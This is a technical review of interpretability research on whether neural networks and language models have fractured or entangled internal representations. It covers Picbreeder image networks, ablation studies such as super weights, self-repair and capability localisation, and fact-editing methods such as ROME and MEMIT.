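The network was trained on only one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded it for storing the symmetry. Learning each half separately fit the pixels just as well as learning one half and mirroring it. A language model is trained on many variations of every common pattern, so keeping a separate mechanism for each variation would use up capacity it needs elsewhere. This difference seems the most serious reason to doubt that the result carries over to language models.

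Kumar and colleagues recognise the problem and ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but they leave the experiment to future work. At some point the network might switch to a unified representation, or it might become more fractured while its loss improved. Researchers would learn much more about scale by training the same small networks on a few thousand skulls than by studying more single images.

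Picbreeder's visitors also guided the evolved network by choosing which pictures to breed, and people tend to like symmetry. They kept breeding from pictures whose offspring looked promising, which favours networks that change in orderly ways. The network trained by gradient descent learned only from pixel colours, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

The choice of image also affected the comparison, because the target was the evolved network's own output, which guaranteed that a tidy solution existed. An arbitrary photograph might not have one. Evolution had also shaped the evolved network's wiring to suit the skull, whereas gradient descent started from a layout in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer.

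Kumar and colleagues tried training networks with the original evolved wiring, but all three attempts got stuck without reproducing the skull. They also trained networks that used only ReLU, in case the evolved network's unusual mix of activation functions (such as sines and bell curves) was causing the disorder, but the neurons were still disorderly.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the evolved wiring in its layered form, gave the other weights new random values and retrained them. Training never recovered the original solution, but the neurons tended towards symmetrical patterns, so the disorder depends partly on the wiring.

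Next they took a densely connected network trained with gradient descent. They repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures closely resembled another neuron's in the same layer, and retrained the network after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons looked clearer and more symmetrical. So some of the fracture seems to be redundancy that researchers can remove after training.

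Do and colleagues scored the result by nudging each nonzero weight and having an AI model judge whether the picture still showed a skull, butterfly or apple. In networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods, no weight passed. With the similarity method, at least 5% of weights passed for every image, and better training algorithms raised the share. The score is crude, since a weight with no effect would also pass.

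Do and colleagues also added or removed up to three layers. For each image, the score improved with depth up to a particular number of layers, then worsened. These results from small networks don't fit a simple account in which scale either reduces or increases entanglement.

The trained skull network may also be orderly along some other set of axes. Kumar and colleagues varied the weights along random directions and also rotated each layer's axes using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The pictures from the rotated axes were slightly more organised than those of the neurons but much less organised than the evolved network's.

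The random directions are the stronger evidence. The evolved skull stayed orderly along them, so a rotated copy of the evolved solution would have too, but the trained skull did not. The test could still miss a few orderly directions among many disorderly ones. In a layer of 20 neurons, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.22 with any particular direction, so moving along it would mostly change other things.

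### Signs of fracture in language models

Most of the evidence that Kumar and colleagues offer for language models comes from the models' behaviour. They told GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had in total. It was right all three times they asked. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong all three times, answering 10 in the published example. Since addition doesn't depend on what is being counted, they conclude that GPT-3 had more than one way of adding.

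GPT-4o showed similar contrasts in the spring of 2025. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but not the words in those positions in a sentence. Its image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

Three attempts at a few hand-picked prompts are weak evidence of fracture, and the failures have other possible explanations. Swapping every other word in a sentence usually ruins the grammar, which can't happen with a list of numbers. GPT-4o changed "am" to "were" or "are" to fit the new subject, despite instructions to leave that word unchanged. Kumar and colleagues reasonably see this as grammar interfering with instruction-following, but that interference doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms for finding the third item in a list. In the ape example, the model may have been trained on too few pictures of ape hands.

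Studies that look inside models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model tracked the board using many narrow rules, including one for what happens to three particular squares after a move to A4. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules, some applying only to certain ranges of numbers. Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating what numbers near 40 and 50 add up to.

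These mechanisms are less elegant than the method children learn at school. It is less clear whether they are fractured, because a rough estimate and other calculations can each contribute part of a single answer. Fracture would mean that the model uses separate mechanisms for adding pencils and adding chickens. Researchers could test this by disabling the mechanisms a model uses to add pencils and checking whether it also fails to add chickens.

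### When the signs disappear

GPT-4 answers the counting question correctly for every kind of object, and Kumar and colleagues accept that signs of fracture can become subtle or vanish as models scale up. The newest models they tested themselves are from spring 2025.

They don't think this settles the matter, because the trained skull network's output is also perfect. GPT-4 may have seen so many sums that its separate mechanisms now cover every common case. Or it may have unified them, perhaps through grokking, in which a network starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples. Later in the paper they lean towards unification in this case, and suggest that GPT-4 saw many more examples of simple arithmetic.

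Good behaviour can't rule out fractured representations in a network. But if failures count as evidence for the fracture hypothesis and successes don't count against it, behavioural tests can never refute it.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, also call for better measures of fracture. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, helped develop the original hypothesis. The most recent sign of trouble the paper cites is a finding by Dong and others that GPT-5 follows instructions 18.3% less well when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. The drop is substantial, but many faults other than fracture could cause it.

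Kumar and colleagues also argue that even if enough examples unify a concept, examples will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, so they expect the most fracture there. Sheppard and colleagues likewise suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of rare topics. They point out that the number of training steps a network needs to grok a problem rises exponentially as its training data shrinks.

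On this view, the trend with scale depends on whether the model or its training data grows. Sheppard and colleagues cite work by Morris and others, who argue that a language model memorises its training data until the dataset passes a threshold that depends on the model's size. If that is right, enlarging a model without adding data should make it more likely to memorise cases separately, while adding data should make it more likely to develop shared mechanisms. A large model could then be less fractured than a small one on common topics but more fractured on rare ones, a difference that an average over all topics would hide.

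### Evidence of shared mechanisms

A network could learn that ice is cold once in English and again in French, which would fracture one fact into two representations. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a larger model shared more features across languages than a smaller one, the opposite of what one would expect if concepts split further as models grow.

The comparison covers only two models, and mechanisms that use the same features could still differ between languages. The result also fits the idea that coverage matters, since concepts that appear in many languages are probably among the most common in the training data. Comparing only rare concepts would be a harder test.

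Sheppard and colleagues see curved features, such as those for counts, colours and the days of the week, as another sign of order. Sparse autoencoders have difficulty with these shapes, but a model's placement of all seven days on one circle reflects something the days have in common.

Theory also suggests that networks will represent independent things separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers a model that must track several parts of the world at once. A joint description of the parts needs as many dimensions as the product of their sizes. If the parts are independent, a factored description loses no information and needs only the sum of their sizes, minus one for each part. It puts each part in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Ten independent yes-or-no facts, for example, need 10 dimensions instead of 1,024.

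A network can therefore save space by representing facts separately when they are independent. In ordinary text they often aren't, and even when they are, training may not find the separate representation. The argument also applies only to entanglement, since a network could keep two subjects completely separate while storing several copies of a mechanism for each.

The design of current models could increase or reduce fracture and entanglement. Kumar and colleagues note that a mixture-of-experts model might separate unrelated functions by sending them to different experts. But several experts might have to learn the same principle independently, which would increase fracture.

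### Training networks towards regular patterns

If gradient descent tends to produce disorder, developers might be able to correct it during training. Sheppard and colleagues tried this with a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). The UFO is an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a very narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds regular patterns more accurately than irregular ones, so its error roughly measures disorder.

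Each training step has three parts:

1. The organizer tries to rebuild the main network's activations. These are first rescaled to a standard size, so that the main network can't reduce the error just by making its activations smaller.
2. The main network's weights change to reduce its ordinary loss plus λ times the organizer's error, where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards regularity.
3. The organizer's weights change too, but it learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would gradually adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them.

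The organizer can use one neuron's activations across all inputs, or a whole layer's activations on one input. Sheppard and colleagues tried both on the Picbreeder butterfly. In their successful runs, the neurons were more symmetrical than those of an ordinary trained network, and some showed the butterfly's main shape. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and both versions reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

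The single-neuron version also produced many near-copies of the same regular pattern. The method penalises complicated patterns but does not directly penalise duplicates, which are easy to compress, so a network could become more regular without becoming more unified.

Sheppard and colleagues ran a numerical test by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because twice 50 is 100, which becomes 3. The model trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and the researchers counted the steps until it solved at least 99% of the other half. They ran each version eight times, both with and without weight decay, which is known to speed up grokking.

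| What the organizer compressed | Median steps with weight decay | Runs that succeeded | Median steps without weight decay | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One neuron's activations across problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | no median | 1 of 8 |
| One layer's activations on one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 66,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One attention link across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
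| One layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |

The best organizer cut the number of steps about twelvefold with weight decay and more than a hundredfold without it. Part of the benefit came from compressing the activations, regardless of what the organizer had learned. When compressing a layer's attention, an organizer with fixed random weights reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, while one that learned reduced it to 13,000.

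The speed-ups also somewhat overstate the method's benefit. They count only the main network's steps and leave out the organizer's extra computation. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the organizers by trial and error, and their baseline used a single setting of weight decay.

Nobody has yet shown that the method reduces fracture in a language model. The single-neuron version needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for text. The whole-layer version avoids this because its size depends only on the width of the layer. But Sheppard and colleagues' current designs still rely on each input position always playing the same role, which is true of division problems but not of sentences.

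## Ablation: what a model loses when a part is removed

Premise 3 holds that removing a component damages unrelated abilities. Classifying neurons, latents and mechanisms as tidy or untidy gives only indirect evidence about this. Ablation tests it directly, provided the experimenter measures both the ability the component supposedly serves and abilities that shouldn't need it.

### Double dissociation

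Suppose removing part A of a model destroys its ability to play chess but not its ability to use French. Part A may be specialized for chess, or chess may just be the more fragile ability, which removing almost any part would ruin first. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they study brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which a second, different injury impairs the other ability but spares the first.

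The invented scores below are for a model that scores 80 on both abilities when intact. Each column is a separate two-by-two experiment.

| Part removed | Double dissociation | Fragile chess | Entanglement | B is a shared hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chess 30, French 79 | Chess 30, French 79 | Chess 30, French 45 | Chess 30, French 79 |
| B | Chess 78, French 35 | Chess 32, French 78 | Chess 50, French 35 | Chess 2, French 1 |

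In a double dissociation, removing A harms chess more than removing B does, and the reverse is true for French, so the result can't come from one ability being more fragile. If the abilities are entangled, each removal damages both. Removing a shared hub, a part that every ability uses, ruins them all, but other parts may still be separable, as A is in the last column.

Testing only two abilities makes it hard to tell a hub from a badly entangled part. Testing more helps, because removing a hub should damage nearly all of them, while removing an entangled part should damage a seemingly unrelated subset.

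The experimenter also needs to know how much damage comes from removing any part at all. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), for example, compares removing parameters shared across languages with removing random ones. The replacement value matters too. Setting a part's output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, which may cause some of the damage. Arora and colleagues used average activations instead, but most of the experiments below use zeros.

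### Parts that break everything

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. According to Apple, whose researchers did the work, deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than that one, did only slight harm.

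A super weight usually sits in an early MLP, where it produces one enormous activation. That activation stays in the residual stream at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight raises the probability of very common words such as "the", so the model favours them over meaningful ones.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied activations rather than weights and found a few that were as much as 100,000 times larger than the others and hardly changed with the input. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur in only two dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The super weight that Apple lists for the same model writes to dimension 2533, so the two groups were probably looking at the same mechanism. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to one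 MLP, where a single input channel controls whether they appear.

Because these activations are nearly constant, they are poor evidence that unrelated knowledge is mixed. A value that is the same for chess and for French contains no information about either. The model needs it for everything, so removing it harms performance on both subjects, but that doesn't show that knowledge of chess and French is stored together.

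Some knowledge may even survive the loss of a hub. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a small test published on a company blog, Wesel (2025) deleted the super weights of a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. The model then wrote gibberish, but it still scored above chance on 570 multiple-choice questions when Wesel compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters.

Hubs change with model size in at least one respect. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied outlier dimensions, which have unusually large values. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with such outliers jumped from 65% to 100%. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Even tiny errors in these values greatly harmed its performance.

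The evidence is much less clear on whether larger models have more hubs or depend on fewer. Apple lists one super weight for the original Llama 7B, two for the 13B version and three for the 30B version, but only one each for Llama 2 7B and 13B, and six for the smaller Phi-3 mini.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, testing 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked units by how much they reacted to noise in the input, then set the top ones to zero until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They call these units neurons, but most of the critical ones are apparently values that an MLP outputs to the residual stream, rather than its hidden units.

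Removing between 3 and 45 units was enough to break each model. In the Llama 3 family, the number rose slightly with size, from 4 at 1 billion parameters to 7 at 70 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the numbers were 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3, in order of size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After the removal, the three largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including code, mathematics and factual questions. Qin and colleagues found the same critical units whatever text or language they used, as one would expect of a hub.

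Models of the same size can differ greatly in how many neurons must be removed to break them. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that removing five neurons broke LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, while InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B took at least 1,200. Mixture-of-experts models vary too. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing three of 6,144 experts made a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model repetitive and uninformative. But Qwen3 was the only mixture-of-experts model in Wesel's test that stopped writing coherently without its suspected super weights. Design and training seem to affect how easily a model breaks more than size does.

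### When removal does little

Removing a part can also change almost nothing, because other parts compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Unlike the recovery in *Cyclic Ablation*, self-repair needs no further training, because later components respond differently as soon as the part is missing.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on a simple task. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to continue with "Mary". Its score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where a logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before turning it into a probability. Some attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) find "Mary" in the text and raise its logit. Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of these retrieval heads to zero and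 split the result into parts:

drop in score = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

- *D* is what the missing heads had been adding directly to the score.
- *R* comes from later heads that normally push the retrieved name back down. When there is less to push down, they push less.
- *B* is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs add.
- *N* is the effect of the final step that rescales the residual stream.

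When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the other components compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. The weaker push-down accounted for 0.32 logits of this, and the other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51.

A model can do without a whole layer for a related reason. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves everything earlier layers wrote. Qin and colleagues cite two studies for the view that middle layers tolerate disruption because information has redundant paths through the network. They consider the first and last layers critical. A model that works without a layer may still have been using it, as GPT-2 XL was using its retrieval heads before they were removed.

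Compensation can make a part that serves two abilities look as if it serves only one. Suppose a model scores 80 on both chess and French, and part A contributes 50 points to each. If a backup can restore 45 points of French but none of chess, removing A lowers chess to 30 and French only to 75, so A looks almost specific to chess.

It can also hide a part that is separate. If A serves only chess, but a backup restores 45 of the 50 points lost, chess falls to 75 and French stays at 80. The experimenter would probably conclude that A does very little.

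Holding the rest of the network at its original outputs helps with both problems, because the backups can't respond. Removing several parts together also helps, because important parts can seem unimportant when removed one at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing any one, two or three of its four critical units raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

### Removing one ability on purpose

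Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code by deleting neurons. They gave each neuron a score:

score = average activation on code / average activation on other text

The averages ignore the sign of each activation. The researchers deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in case other neurons had taken over, and repeated the process.

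Pruning the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model until its accuracy at predicting code fell by about 80% also lowered its accuracy on general text by about 20%. Lighter pruning lowered accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled.

That side effect is fairly large, but the two kinds of text are related, since code is full of English words. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages, while an image classifier's ability to recognise birds was highly separable from its ability to recognise other things. The side effect therefore seems to depend on how much the two abilities have in common. Pochinkov and Schoots also removed general text ability while trying to keep code, and again damaged the target more than the ability they meant to keep. This is one of the few results that resemble a double dissociation.

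Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, may also affect how separable a model's abilities are. OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout, and Pythia was not. In versions with 1.3 or 1.4 billion parameters, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 60 percentage points for OPT, 52 for Galactica and 46 for Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities less separable by encouraging redundancy. The three families also differ in other ways, so dropout may not be the cause.

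The method also reduced the share of toxic outputs in GPT-2 Large from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. Llama 2 7B did just as well at first, but after two rounds of pruning 0.5% of its MLP neurons, its perplexity rose above 100,000 and its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they had deleted neurons with very large activations. If so, the model collapsed because the pruning accidentally removed neurons that much of the network depends on, not because it removed toxicity.

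Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed attention heads instead. Testing every head separately takes a long time, so they switched off random sets of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and fitted

accuracy = baseline + the sum of the effects of the missing heads

with a penalty that pushes most of the effects to zero. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 tests were enough to find heads that mattered, compared with 5,120 for a step-by-step search. Removing the top five lowered accuracy on school-level word problems by 41 percentage points and on plain arithmetic by 60, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. Nobody had trained these heads to specialise, so Bair and colleagues see them as evidence that models organise themselves into modules.

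The small side effects result partly from how they chose the heads. They first set aside "universal heads", whose removal damages many abilities at once. Removing one of these from the same model lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks. On one programming test, the damaged model returned a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question. On another, it repeated the same symbol. Setting universal heads aside is reasonable if they are hubs, but the results then show only that *some* important heads are specialised. The formula also assumes that the effects of missing heads add up, so it could undervalue a head if others can do its job well.

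It is also unclear how much mathematics these heads contain. Two of the five account for 35 of the 41 points, and earlier work found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't find the numbers will fail at arithmetic even if everything else it uses for mathematics is intact. Removing most of the other heads while keeping the task's heads also gave poor results, so the task's heads are necessary but far from sufficient.

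Researchers have tried the same approach on language. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and reports separate circuits for different functions, such as grammatical fluency. Qin and colleagues mention a study in which disrupting a large group of neurons selectively damaged a model's grasp of syntax.

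### Separating recitation from reasoning

An experimenter can also remove parts of the weights that don't correspond to any neuron or head. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training data word for word.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along some direction. Reciting a passage depends on a few precise directions, so the curvature along them is high for that passage. But each passage has its own directions, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many texts use stay curved. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove recitation and keep general abilities.

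For each weight matrix *W*, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. Find the main directions *v*ⱼ along which the matrix's inputs vary, and the main directions *u*ᵢ along which changes to its outputs would affect the loss. Each direction has a strength, *μ*ⱼ for inputs and *λ*ᵢ for outputs.
2. Rewrite the matrix as *W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, a sum of pieces that each read one input direction and write to one output direction.
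3. Estimate the curvature of each piece as *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. Keep the most curved pieces until they make up 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, an older method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove.

| Test (% correct) | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
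|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School-level maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
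| Judging sentences about sports | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The curvature edit hurt arithmetic and recall of facts but did little harm to logical reasoning or answering questions about a supplied text. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on very common kinds of fact hardly changed.

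It is debatable whether this counts as damage to *unrelated* abilities, because recalling a fact is a kind of memorisation, and a model may have memorised the answers to many sums. But Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions might instead contain precise mechanisms that the model seldom uses. In that case, the edit removes rarely used mechanisms in general, including recitation.

Reasoning survives the loss of the flat directions, but this is also only half of a double dissociation, because nobody has shown that recitation survives the loss of the curved ones. Factual recall and arithmetic may simply be easier to disrupt than logical reasoning. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. That is about a 6% rise in loss, roughly twice what Tigges and colleagues allowed when they switched off weak neurons.

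The comparison with BalancedSubnet matters more for premise 3. Both methods nearly eliminated recitation of the training passages and raised perplexity by similar amounts, but they harmed different abilities. BalancedSubnet mostly preserved facts but did much worse on sports sentences. If the damage came only from how the network mixes recitation with other abilities, the two methods should have harmed similar abilities. A bad side effect from one method therefore doesn't show that a cleaner removal is impossible.

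### The same removal in small and large models

Few studies repeat the same ablation across model sizes. Even broad surveys often keep size fixed. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), for example, covers five models, all with about 1 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues also edited a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but tested only its recitation and perplexity. Pochinkov and Schoots compared several sizes, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found their method less selective on the smaller models, which is the opposite of what the entanglement claim predicts.

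Bair and colleagues provide the clearest figures because they removed five heads from each of six models and measured both the target ability and others. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

| Model | Maths, without maths heads | General benchmarks, without maths heads | Code, without code heads | General benchmarks, without code heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
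| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 2.2 |

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly. The Llama models broadly fit this, but the Qwen models don't. Among the Qwen models, maths scores fall least in the largest and code scores fall most in the smallest. The drops are hard to compare across sizes, because a weaker model has fewer points to lose and five heads are a smaller share of a larger model. The side effects, which are easier to interpret, always stay below 4 points and don't rise consistently with size, though general benchmarks could miss damage to a narrow skill.

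As models grow, dependence on universal heads increases in Llama and decreases in Qwen. Removing the single most important head lowers scores on the general benchmarks by 24 points in Llama 1B, 33 in Llama 3B and 38 in Llama 8B. In Qwen, the drop is 5 points at 7B and 2 at 14B.

Reliance on the same few attention heads across subjects seems to disappear as models grow. Bair and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity depended on the same one or two heads in the 1B and 3B Llama models. Removing one of these heads also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to about chance, while accuracy on three other benchmarks held up. All the affected tests use a similar multiple-choice format, so the heads probably handle the format rather than the knowledge. The 8B model had no such heads, but its hazardous knowledge was hard to remove by any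 method they tried, and the three subjects still overlapped.

Self-repair also changes with model size, which complicates all these comparisons. Gupta and colleagues ran their retrieval experiment on six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablations so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to its score.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Drop in the final score (logits) | Share of the loss that reached the output |
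|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss and scored slightly higher than before, while the larger ones made up for less than half of it. This is partly because the smallest model normally lowers the retrieved name's logit by 1.1, so it can recover a lot by lowering it less, but the largest lowers it by only 0.2.

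Larger models still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads in the 12B model from responding, the drop grew by another 0.30 logits. The backup response involves more heads in the larger model. It took 34 heads to supply at least 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model. Some of these responses may cancel one another out, but the researchers haven't tested this.

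The experiment covers one narrow task and measures no unrelated ability, so it can't show whether mixing grows with size. But if self-repair weakens in the same way for other abilities, the same ablation will do more visible harm in a larger model than in an equally entangled smaller one. Larger side effects in the larger model would then be evidence of more mixing only if the experimenter had also measured self-repair in both models.

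## Editing single facts

Editing a fact is harder to do cleanly than ablation, which only removes something, because the model has to give a particular new answer however the question is phrased and otherwise behave as before. If unrelated knowledge is thoroughly mixed, even one small correction should also change the model's answers about facts that have nothing to do with it.

### A layer as a lookup table

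Much of the research on editing builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. For example, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back.

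Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

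ROME treats one of these MLPs as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token. The layer's second weight matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, *k*ₑ, by running the model on the name after various short random texts and averaging the neuron activations.
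2. Search for a value, *v*ₑ, that makes the model give the new answer. The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" unchanged, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. Change *W* so that it returns the new value for that key:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*ₑ), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*ₑ

The matrix *C* records how strongly the neurons fire, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*ₑ gives exactly *v*ₑ. For any other key *k*, the layer's output shifts by

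*p* × (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ), where *p* = *u*ᵀ*k* / (*u*ᵀ*k*ₑ)

The edit therefore applies the same change to every other fact, scaled by *p*, with no change at *p* = 0 and the full change at *p* = 1.

An example with two neurons shows what *C* does. Suppose the first neuron fires on nearly all text and the second rarely, so *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited subject activates both equally, so its key is (1, 1) and *u* is (0.01, 1). A text that activates only the first neuron has a *p* of about 0.01 and hardly changes. Without *C*, its *p* would be 0.5. But a text that activates only the second neuron has a *p* of about 0.99. ROME therefore protects common patterns of activity well, but protects rare ones that resemble the edited key much less.

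MEMIT, a successor that Meng and others also published in 2022, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Pierre Curie becomes a physician

Researchers usually score an edit on success, generalisation and locality. An edit succeeds if the model now prefers the new answer, and it generalises if the model also prefers that answer for rephrased prompts. It is local if the model still gives the old answer for similar subjects where that answer is true.

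Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. The edit generalised to other prompts. The model completed a sentence about Curie's collaborators with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and given a differently worded prompt, it wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. The edit was also local, since the model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, roughly as it had before. After edits with two other methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

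They then tested thousands of false facts like this one, each in a fresh copy of the model. These are the results for 2,000 edits of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method | Success (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
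| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The same fact in the same model can be easy or hard to isolate, depending on the editing method. Fine-tuning made the model give the new answer for most similar subjects too, while ROME lowered locality by only about 4 points. In the smaller GPT-2 XL, ROME lowered locality by about 3 points, from 78.1% to 75.4%. The difference between the two drops is within the margin of error, and the models come from different families, so the comparison isn't useful evidence about scale.

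Locality is a demanding test in one respect, because it checks similar subjects, where spillover is most likely. Another test checked a randomly chosen fact after each edit. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these facts was between 23.2% and 24.9% with every editing method, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. This is some evidence that single edits do little harm to unrelated facts, but the model knew so few of these facts that the test could miss a lot of damage.

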